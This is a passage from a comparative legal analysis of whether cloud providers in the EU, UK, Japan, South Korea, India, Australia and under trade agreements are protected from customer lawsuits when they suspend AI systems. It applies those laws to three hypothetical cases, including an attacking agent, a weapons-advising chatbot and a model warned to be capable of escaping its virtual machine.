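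Case 1 shows how a poor explanation could become expensive. If the provider tells the customer on the first day which companies have complained, the customer could produce its contracts with them that afternoon and have service restored the next morning. If the provider writes only that it has "security concerns", the customer might spend eight more days finding out what they are. At $61,440 a day, that delay would cost $491,520 in processor time, plus whatever share of the $5 million in other losses arose after the first day. The provider could object that Article 17 requires it to identify a complainant only where "strictly necessary", but the customer needs the target's name to show that a disputed break-in was authorised.

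National law determines the details of these claims, so it is unsettled whether a contract that excludes lost profits also excludes them from a claim under Article 54.

### A mistaken restriction in the Netherlands

A Dutch court has already held a service liable for an honest mistake, though on a tiny scale. Twitter, now X, had made a paying user's account harder to find after an automated system meant to stop child abuse material reacted to one of his posts, which contained none. According to the DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, X readily admitted the error and had already lifted the restriction, but argued that hiding an account from search broke neither its terms nor Article 17.

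The court found that X had breached its contract with the user and that the filter's good purpose did not excuse the breach. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court also found X had breached Article 17, because its first two replies to the user were too vague, and Article 12, because its help centre did not let users communicate effectively with the company. X had to pay the legal costs and the compensation the user had asked for, which he had estimated at $1.87, according to the English text of the judgment from Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024).

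The user was a consumer, and the court applied consumer law as well as the DSA, so a business renting processors could rely on only part of the judgment. Still, X did not defeat the claim, even though it had the facts that a US service would want for a Section 230 defence: a voluntary measure, an obviously objectionable target and an admitted mistake.

Regulators offer a suspended customer limited help. They can fine a provider up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act, and Article 53 of the Act lets customers complain to them about infringements. But according to Bulgaria's communications regulator, Article 53 does not cover complaints from customers who merely disagree with a provider's decision to close an account (CRC, *Disagreement with a provider's decision*).

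### The duty to report threats to life

Article 18 requires a host to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. The host must hand over all the relevant information it has. If it cannot identify the member state concerned, it must inform the police in the state where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol (the EU's police agency), or both.

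In Case 2, where transcripts suggest that a user is building a biological weapon, this duty would probably require a report the same day, before any specialist has reviewed the answers. In Case 1, a break-in at an accounting firm would not threaten life, but one at a hospital might. Case 3 probably requires no report, because the laboratory has warned about what a model might do, not that any person is about to commit a crime.

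Article 18 requires only a report. It does not require the provider to suspend the system, and it gives no immunity for doing so. It also does not expressly protect the provider from lawsuits over the report, although a legal duty to disclose is usually a good defense to a claim that the disclosure was wrongful. Recital 56 states that hosts must respect people's other legal rights when they report, so the provider should not send the police every conversation on the machine.

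### Security law: NIS2 and Germany's telecoms rule

The DSA is mainly about content. A provider hosting an AI agent that is carrying out cyberattacks would also look to the NIS2 Directive of 2022, the EU's main cybersecurity law, which member states implement through their own legislation. It covers cloud computing and data centre firms, except most small ones.

Article 21 of NIS2 requires these firms to manage risks to the systems they use, and to prevent or minimise the effect of incidents on their customers "and on other services". Those last words help the provider in Case 1 because they suggest that stopping an attack on outsiders is part of a cloud firm's job. CISA 2015 leaves open whether a provider may act for anyone but itself. However, the measures under NIS2 must be proportionate, and the directive does not excuse a firm that breaks a contract while taking them.

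Article 23 of NIS2 requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Under the same article, "the mere act of notification" does not subject the firm to increased liability. This narrow protection is the closest NIS2 comes to an immunity. A customer could not argue that a provider owes more because it reported the agent to the authorities, but the clause does not stop the customer from suing over the suspension or using other evidence to prove its case. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, which would reduce paperwork but would not protect providers that suspend a system.

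German law comes much closer to what a provider needs. Section 169 of the Telecommunications Act covers disruptions that come from a user's computers, such as attacks sent from a machine that a criminal has infected. The telecoms firm must tell the user about the problem and, where feasible, about tools to fix it. If the user has not fixed the problem promptly or is unlikely to, the firm may then restrict, redirect or cut off the user's service until the disruption ends, provided this is necessary to protect its own systems or those of other users.

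In the terms used for the US statutes, this is an authorisation, not an immunity. A German court would probably treat a cut-off that met the conditions as lawful, so a claim that it was wrongful should fail. But the conditions are demanding. The section refers to an actual disruption, not a suspected one, so a provider that was wrong about the facts would have to persuade a court that an honest and reasonable mistake is enough. In Case 1, the customer would argue that the break-in disrupted nobody because the targets had agreed to it.

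The larger obstacle is that § 169 applies to telecommunications services, which mainly carry signals. A firm that sells internet connections can use it, but renting out processors is not a telecommunications service. A cloud firm that also sells network access might rely on it to block the agent's traffic, but probably not to pause the machines. If the German parliament extended the section to cloud firms and added the word "suspected", it would cover Case 1 fairly well. Cases 2 and 3 would still not be covered, because neither involves a disruption.

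### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems but places almost no duties on a firm that only rents out the computers they run on. Its main duties fall on "providers", which in the Act means those who develop an AI system or have one developed and put it on the market, and on "deployers", who use one professionally. Importers and distributors also have duties.

A developer that thinks its high-risk system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious risk must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities. The European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. A host may well have to carry out such a decision, but these rules apply to the developer or the deployer, and the Act gives the host no separate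 power or defence.

A cloud firm has its own duties when it does more than host. It may be a distributor if it sells access to other companies' AI systems through an online catalogue, and it is a "provider" under the Act if it sells a model it trained. A firm that supplies services used in a high-risk system may also need a written agreement with the developer on the information and technical access it will give. A host could use that agreement to specify when it may suspend the system.

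The AI Act does not change the DSA's liability rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU's omnibus amendments took effect on July 27 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These dates matter to developers and deployers, but the amendments do not appear to create a duty or an immunity for hosts.

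### The United Kingdom: contract first

The DSA does not apply in the UK, which has left the EU. The UK kept a 2002 rule that protects hosts from liability for unlawful information they did not know about, but no UK statute generally protects a host that wrongly cuts off a customer.

A provider's main protection is its suspension clause. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that contracts on its own written standard terms can limit its liability for breach only if the limit is reasonable. The same test applies to a term that lets the business provide nothing, or something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected. The provider must prove that the term is reasonable. The court looks at what the parties knew when they made the contract, not at how the suspension turned out.

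A clause that allows suspension on reasonable suspicion of an attack should pass the test easily. A clause that allows suspension at any time, for any reason, while the customer keeps paying, is more likely to fail. A large AI company that negotiated its contract may get no help from the Act, since courts expect well-advised businesses to protect their own interests. The test also doesn't apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it.

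English courts also limit how a firm uses a power that depends on its own judgement. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a dispute over an employer's finding that a missing seaman had killed himself, the UK Supreme Court held that the employer had to reach its decision rationally and consider the relevant matters. A provider can meet that standard even if it is wrong about the facts, but probably not if it ignored the customer's proof that the targets had agreed to the test.

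Even without a statutory immunity, the customer's position outside contract is weak. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, refused to extend conversion, a property claim, to things without physical form, so a customer would be unlikely to succeed with it over locked model weights. The court also held that the main claims of interference with business require an intention to cause loss. A provider that makes an honest mistake about safety rarely has that intention, though one that wanted to take a rival's clients might.

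### Pending UK legislation

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the country's 2018 security regulations, which already cover cloud services. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, the bill would extend the regulations to most data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt and to some firms that manage other companies' IT. By the time Mondaq published *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill had reached the report stage in the House of Lords, one of the last stages before a bill becomes law.

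The Bill would include more detail on when providers must report than on when they may suspend. Felix's *Building a resilient nation* lists a first notification within 24 hours, a full report within 72 hours, and fines of up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover. A government amendment of October 19 concerns AI directly. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow.

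Its most useful part for a provider is ministers' power to issue binding national security directions, which Felix also describes. English contract law generally excuses a party from doing something that has become illegal. A valid direction to stop running a model should therefore protect the provider from a customer's claim for as long as the direction lasts, but an informal request, such as a phone call from a minister, would not.

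The UK government has separately proposed a new defence to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to impair it through unauthorised acts. In December 2025, when the defence was still only a proposal, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said ministers wanted to protect researchers who find and report security flaws, if they met certain safeguards.

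Such a defence would do little for a host, because a host rarely needs one to pause its own machines. It would also cover only criminal charges, so the customer could still sue for breach of contract.

### Case 1 in both legal systems

Suppose the provider in Case 1 receives complaints from three companies at noon, with server logs and the agent's addresses.

In the EU, detailed complaints can count as formal notices under Article 16 of the DSA. If a diligent host could tell from them, without a detailed legal examination, that the activity was illegal, the provider is treated as knowing about it and must act quickly to keep its exemption. It is doubtful that this applies here, because the logs cannot show that the targets had agreed to the activity. But the provider cannot know at noon that they had agreed, so it has good reason to act.

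The provider should first block the agent's traffic to the three companies, which is the proportionate response Article 14 requires. If the agent finds another route, the provider has evidence that only a pause will work. The same afternoon, it should send the customer the logs and its reasons, and ask whether the companies authorised the attack. If they confirm this by evening, the customer will have lost a few hours and the provider will probably owe little or nothing.

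If the provider instead paused everything at once and stayed silent for nine days, its contract might still cover the first day, but the remaining eight would be hard to defend. The customer could claim for breach of contract, and separately under Article 54 for disproportionate suspension and failure to give reasons. Under AWS's European terms, proof of gross negligence would expose the provider to liability for the full $5,552,960.

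In the UK, the provider would have no DSA exemption to protect and the customer would have no statutory right to reasons or compensation, so the outcome would depend on the suspension clause in their contract. Terms like AWS's should protect a reasonable decision to suspend. Terms like Microsoft's, which require an actual violation, would probably leave the provider in breach from the first hour. The customer would then recover its $552,960 in processor fees unless a reasonable term prevented it. To recover the other $5 million, the customer would have to persuade a judge that the exclusion of lost profits was unreasonable when the parties signed, which is difficult for a company that rents a thousand processors and employs its own lawyers.

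## Protection in Asia, Australia and trade agreements

Japan and Australia, unlike the EU, bar some lawsuits by customers that a host cut off by mistake, and South Korea lets data centres suspend a tenant whose systems threaten their networks. Legislators wrote these laws mostly to deal with defamation, telephone crime or scams, so the laws often don't cover suspending an AI system. Two trade agreements use much broader wording, but a provider probably cannot rely on them in court.

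### Japan: reasonable belief or seven days' silence

Japan passed its Provider Liability Limitation Act in 2001. It became the Information Distribution Platform Act on April 1, 2025, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Article 3(2), the rule on mistaken removals, stayed in the renamed act, and the ministry reprints it in a July 2026 handout, *情報流通プラットフォーム対処法第３条の概要*.

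Japan's *Act on the Limitation of Liability of Specified Telecommunications Service Providers* (2001, English text from Japanese Law Translation) exempts a provider that stops information from reaching the public from liability for "any damages incurred by the sender" if the provider did no more than necessary and met either of two conditions.

The first is *reasonable belief*, which requires the provider to have had "adequate grounds" to believe that the information unjustly violated somebody's rights. An official commentary, the ministry's *特定電気通信役務提供者の損害賠償責任の制限及び発信者情報の開示に関する法律* (2017), explains that this excuses a provider that believed so wrongly, as long as it took ordinary care and could not help believing it. One example is a provider that checked with the sender or made other sufficient inquiries.

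The alternative is an *inquiry*. Someone who claims that the information violates their rights must identify the information, the right and the reason. The provider passes this to the sender and asks for consent to the removal. If the sender does not object within seven days of receiving the request, the provider can remove the information without deciding who is right. Under the US copyright procedure, by contrast, the customer can object only after the removal.

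According to the commentary, the immunity covers breach of contract as well as torts. One of its diagrams shows a lawsuit in which a customer accuses its web host of failing to store and transmit its information, and lists both conditions for immunity among the host's defences. Whether Section 230(c)(2) covers breach of contract is still an open question. However, the provider has to prove that it met the conditions, and the parties can agree on a different rule in their contract. Article 3(2) covers only damages, so it would not stop a customer from seeking an order to restore service.

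The Japanese law is much less useful for the kinds of harm that a dangerous AI system might cause. It covers only harm that comes from transmitting information to the public and violates a particular person's rights. The commentary excludes email because it is one-to-one communication. It also excludes obscene or violent material that harms society without violating any individual's rights.

The agent in Case 1 (the attacking agent) sends commands to particular computers, not to the public. The chatbot in Case 2 (the weapons adviser) may be open to everyone, but help towards a biological weapon endangers people in general, and any injury would come from using the weapon. In Case 3 (the precaution), the model has published nothing. The extent of the suspension would also be a problem because, according to the commentary, deleting everything a sender has stored is excessive when the provider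 could have deleted only the disputed part.

Article 3(2) fits better if a customer offers stolen model weights for public download. The developer could complain that this violates its copyright, and the provider could remove the file if the customer did not object within seven days. Under this inquiry procedure, the provider would not have to decide whether copyright protects weights.

Japan's pharmaceuticals law also gives immunity to services that remove unlawful drug advertisements at the request of the health minister or a prefectural governor. A ministry working group's draft report, *デジタル空間における情報流通の諸課題への対処に関する検討会 制度ワーキンググループ 中間取りまとめ（案）* (June 2025), discusses extending this immunity to other illegal information. The working group worried that services would delete whatever officials asked them to without judging it themselves, which could amount to censorship. It also accepted that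 services without immunity might hesitate to remove material, and it left the question for further study.

### South Korea: two very different provisions

South Korea's Network Act lets people complain to an online service about information that they say invades their privacy, damages their reputation or otherwise violates their rights. The service may have to block access to it for up to 30 days while the dispute continues. The Constitutional Court upheld this temporary block in 2020, in a decision that CYRILLA's *Case on Taking a Temporary Measure on the Information Disclosed* (2020) summarises.

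Under Article 44-2(6), a service that takes these measures *may* have its liability reduced or removed, so a provider cannot know in advance how much protection it will get. It is also unclear whose claims the provision covers. It can be read as limiting either liability for the harm that the information caused, which would protect the service from the complainant, or liability for the measure itself, which would protect it from the person it blocked. Only the second reading would help a provider that a customer sues over a suspension. The provision also depends on a complaint about personal rights, which none of the three test cases involves.

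A less familiar part of the same Act is closer to what a cloud firm needs. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2024) lists it as Article 46-2, on emergency measures by operators of "integrated information and communication facilities", which are roughly data centres. It lets the operator suspend all or part of a tenant's service, as its terms of service provide, in any of these situations:

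- The operator judges that something abnormal in the tenant's systems may seriously disrupt other tenants' networks or the facility's own.
- The operator judges that an attack from outside may seriously disrupt the facility.
- A serious security incident has occurred, and the science ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency asks for the suspension.

The operator must immediately tell the tenant why and for how long it is suspending the service, and must restore it as soon as the reason ends.

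Article 46-2 authorises suspension under the operator's contract terms but does not grant immunity. If those terms contain a matching clause, a suspension within that clause should not be a breach of contract. The first two situations depend on the operator's judgement that disruption *may* follow, so a mistake about the danger need not make the suspension unlawful.

However, the article protects the data centre and its tenants, not the outside world. In Case 1 the agent was attacking other companies, so the provider would have to show that the attack also threatened its own network, or wait for an official request. In Case 3, the laboratory's warning that the model could break out of its virtual machine concerns a danger the article covers, but the customer would object that nothing abnormal had happened yet. Strange network traffic from the model would make the provider's case much stronger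 than the warning alone.

South Korea has since amended the Network Act to deal with false and manipulated information. According to the law firm BKL, large services must now respond to reports of such material and publish transparency reports, duties that have little to do with renting out processors.

### India: protecting the exemption

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects intermediaries, including web hosts, from liability for information that other people supply. One condition is that the intermediary does not select or modify the information in a transmission, so a host that removes some material might worry that the removal counts as selecting.

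Under a proviso to rule 3(1)(d) of India's Intermediary Guidelines of 2021, an intermediary that voluntarily removes or disables access to certain listed kinds of information does not break the conditions of section 79 of the Information Technology Act. The list includes computer code designed to disrupt other computers, so an agent that really was attacking other companies might well qualify.

Like Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the proviso preserves the host's exemption but does not expressly make the host immune from a claim by the person whose information it removed. The host could argue that such a claim is still about "third party information", which section 79 covers. The customer could reply, more convincingly, that it is suing over the host's own decision to break a contract.

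The rules also require an intermediary to tell its users that it may end their access if they break its own rules. This supports a suspension clause against a customer that has broken those rules, but none of the three customers had.

### Australia: carriers that act against crime

Australia comes closest to a general immunity for honest mistakes, but gives it mainly to telecommunications firms. The Telecommunications Act 1997 imposes duties on *carriers*, which own network infrastructure, and *carriage service providers*, which use such infrastructure to sell communications services to the public. Section 313(1) requires both to do their best to prevent criminals from using telecommunications networks and facilities. Section 313(3) requires them to give officials whatever help is reasonably necessary for purposes such as enforcing the criminal law and safeguarding national security.

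Under section 313(5), a firm is not liable to "an action or other proceeding for damages" over something it did in good faith to perform these duties. The immunity also covers good-faith compliance with certain directions from the communications regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority.

These words should cover a damages claim for breach of contract, and they do not depend on whether anything is "objectionable". They do not clearly cover a refund claim, so the customer might still recover its $552,960 in processor fees. They also do not bar an order to restore service.

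In Case 1, the companies had agreed to the attack, so there was no crime to prevent, and the customer could argue that the provider was not performing any duty. The provider would reply that preventing crime means acting before anyone can prove it, and that good-faith immunity would achieve little if it covered only firms that turned out to be right. The provider's reading is probably better, if it had real grounds for its suspicion.

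Most cloud firms have a weaker claim to protection, because renting out processors is not a carriage service. A firm that also sells network connections may be a carriage service provider for that part of its business. Section 313 would then give it a reasonable argument for blocking the agent's traffic. The firm could try to extend that argument to the processors, since the Act defines "facility" broadly enough to include equipment used in connection with a network, but a court might still treat renting out the machines as a separate business.

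Section 313 can also protect firms when a request causes unintended harm. In 2013, Australia's financial regulator asked internet providers to block the IP address of a suspected fraud site, without realising that more than 1,000 other sites shared it. If the owners of those sites had sued the providers for damages, section 313(5) would have been the obvious defence. The incident also shows why providers should ask officials exactly what a proposed block will affect.

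An official's phone call to a carrier in Case 3 could therefore matter much more in Australia than in the United States. A carrier that complied in good faith could claim immunity even without a formal order, if the help requested was reasonably necessary to safeguard national security.

A cloud firm that is not a carrier may be protected under Part 15 of the same Act, which lets certain security and police agencies send a *technical assistance request* to a much wider group, including firms whose online services have users in Australia. The firm can refuse, but if it complies, it is not civilly liable for doing so. Parliament designed these requests mainly to help investigators with encrypted communications, so the firm would have to establish that a request to pause a model falls within the agency's powers.

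### Australia: 28 days to investigate a suspected scam

The Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 comes closer to describing a precautionary suspension than any other law discussed here. It requires regulated firms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Because firms will sometimes disrupt innocent activity, the Act also gives them a safe harbour while they investigate.

The protection starts when the firm has *actionable scam intelligence*, which means reasonable grounds to suspect that an activity connected with its service is a scam. The firm is then not liable in civil proceedings for disrupting the activity if it meets these conditions:

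- It acts in good faith and in compliance with the framework.
- Its action is reasonably proportionate to the suspected scam, given the information it could be expected to have.
- It acts within 28 days of first having the intelligence, or until it reasonably concludes whether the activity is a scam, if that is sooner.
- If it finds that the activity is not a scam, it promptly reverses the action where this is reasonably practicable.

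The 28-day limit gives a firm a reason to investigate, since its protection ends whether or not it has reached an answer. The duty to reverse a suspension also protects the customer without requiring a counter-notice or a lawsuit. The nine-day suspension in the test cases would fall well within the limit. A full 28-day suspension would cost the customer $1,720,320 in processor time, so the proportionality requirement would matter more as the days passed.

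The Act's definition of a scam excludes all three cases, because a scam has to involve an attempt to deceive a consumer into doing something that would cause loss or harm. Breaking into a company's server does not usually involve deceiving a consumer, and neither does giving someone accurate instructions for a weapon. A model that might escape is not attempting to deceive anyone. The safe harbour would help a firm act against an AI agent that phoned pensioners and pretended to be their bank, but only if the framework regulated that firm.

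The Act took effect in February 2025, but the framework's duties apply only to sectors that a minister has designated. The government named banks, telecommunications firms and certain digital platforms as the first candidates, and in late 2025 it consulted on designations and detailed codes. A firm can use the safe harbour only if its sector is designated when it acts. General cloud hosting was not among the first candidates, so a cloud firm should check the current designations before relying on the safe harbour.

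If the Australian parliament added computer attacks to the suspected activities that a firm may disrupt, and designated cloud hosting, the safe harbour would cover Case 1 almost exactly, because the provider had complaints from several companies, could have begun with a narrow block, and restored service when it learned the truth. Covering Case 3 would still require a definition of danger that did not depend on what the model was already doing.

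### Australia: obeying an emergency direction

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 expressly covers some cloud firms. Its "critical data storage or processing assets" include computing services that governments use, and services that hold important business data for operators of other critical infrastructure.

If a serious incident such as a cyberattack affects a critical asset, or is about to, the Minister for Home Affairs can authorise the department's secretary to direct a firm to act. The incident must pose a material risk of serious harm to Australia's stability, defence or national security. The minister must also be satisfied that the firm is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, and that the direction is proportionate and technically feasible. An authorisation can last up to 20 days.

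A firm that complies in good faith with a direction under the Australian law is not liable for damages, and neither are its staff. Like an order under the US Defense Production Act, the direction could protect a provider from a customer's entire damages claim. Officials' power to stop computing is less doubtful under the Australian law than under the US Act, because the Australian law was written for emergencies that include attacks on computers.

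In Case 1, officials could use the power if the agent appeared to be breaking into a power grid's control systems, but not if the target was an ordinary accounting firm. Case 2 is unlikely to qualify unless the threatened weapon would affect critical infrastructure. In Case 3, the warning would have to describe an imminent incident, not merely a capability. The immunity would not cover anything the provider did before the direction arrived or after it ended.

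### Two trade agreements that copy Section 230

The United States wrote the substance of Section 230 into two trade agreements. Article 19.17 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) has applied since July 2020, although Mexico had three more years to comply. Article 18 of the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement took effect in January 2020.

Both agreements bar member governments from holding a supplier or user of an interactive computer service liable for voluntarily restricting access, in good faith, to material that it considers "harmful or objectionable". They omit Section 230's list of examples, so a customer could not use that list to argue for a narrow reading of "objectionable". "Harmful" also fits instructions for a biological weapon well. The provider would still have to show that an AI system is "material" and that pausing the system restricts access to it.

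However, each article is a promise between governments. Canada's obligation to the United States does not necessarily give a cloud firm a defence when a customer sues it in Toronto. If a court made the firm pay, another government could complain that Canada had broken its promise, but the complaint would not cancel the judgment.

The position depends on the country:

- In the *United States*, the statute that implements the USMCA says that nobody except the federal government has a cause of action or defence under the agreement. A provider might still cite Article 19.17 as evidence of how to read Section 230, but a judge could give it little weight.
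- *Canadian* courts generally apply a treaty only to the extent that legislation has made it part of Canadian law, and Canada has not passed a general equivalent of Section 230(c)(2).
- *Mexico's* constitution makes treaties part of national law, so a provider has its best chance there. It could argue that a court which awards damages is the state "imposing liability". The customer would reply that the article needs legislation to work, and that Mexico agreed to apply it consistently with its constitutional guarantees of free expression.
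- *Japan* also treats treaties as part of its law, but letters exchanged with the digital trade agreement record that it did not have to change its existing rules on liability. A Japanese court would therefore probably apply Article 3(2), with its narrower conditions.

The USMCA provided for a joint review on July 1, 2026, which could not by itself end the agreement. If the three governments do not all agree to extend it, they must meet every year, and the agreement continues until July 2036 unless a country withdraws on six months' notice. A renegotiated text could change or remove Article 19.17, so a provider should confirm that the article is still in force before citing it.

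If Congress repealed Section 230(c)(2) while the article remained in force, the United States might breach its agreement with Canada and Mexico, but an American provider still could not use the agreement as a defence.

### Who is protected, and for how long

| Law | Who is protected | From whose claims | For which harm | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Article 3(2) | Services that carry information to the public, including web hosts | The sender's | Violation of a person's rights by published information | No fixed limit; only the necessary measure |
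| South Korea, Article 44-2(6) | Online services | Unclear: the complainant's, the sender's or both | Violation of privacy, reputation or other personal rights | Temporary blocks last up to 30 days |
| South Korea, Article 46-2 | Data centre operators | The tenant's, through the contract | Serious disruption of the facility or other tenants; serious incidents on official request | Until the reason ends |
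| India, rule 3(1)(d) | Intermediaries, including web hosts | Mainly those of people harmed by hosted information | Listed kinds of unlawful or harmful information | No fixed limit |
| Australia, section 313(5) | Carriers and carriage service providers | Anyone's, for damages | Crime; threats to national security on official request | No fixed limit |
| Australia, scams framework | Firms in designated sectors | Anyone's, in civil proceedings | Suspected scams | Up to 28 days |
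| Australia, critical infrastructure law | Firms under a direction | Anyone's, for damages | Serious incidents affecting critical infrastructure | While the direction lasts, under an authorisation of up to 20 days |
| Trade agreements | Interactive computer services, but mostly not in court | Anyone's, as a promise between governments | Material the service considers harmful or objectionable | While the agreement is in force |

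In Case 1, the provider is most likely to have immunity in Australia if it also sells network connections and blocks the agent's traffic. To be protected for the nine-day pause, it would probably need a technical assistance request or an emergency direction. In South Korea, it could rely on Article 46-2 if the attack also threatened its own network and its terms contained a matching clause.

In Case 2, an Australian carrier could argue that it was preventing a crime, because helping someone make a biological weapon may be an offence. Blocking the chatbot's traffic would fit the duty to prevent crime and would be enough to stop the answers reaching users. The Japanese and South Korean laws would not help, because neither the danger to the public nor the harmless answers violated a particular person's rights. In India, the proviso might preserve the provider's exemption, but the customer could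 still sue for breach of contract.

In Case 3, none of these laws clearly protects a provider that acts only on the laboratory's warning. South Korea's Article 46-2 comes closest if the model has already behaved abnormally and could disrupt the data centre. In Australia, if there is time, the provider should call the authorities before it pauses the machines, because a request or direction from them could give it an immunity that the warning alone does not.
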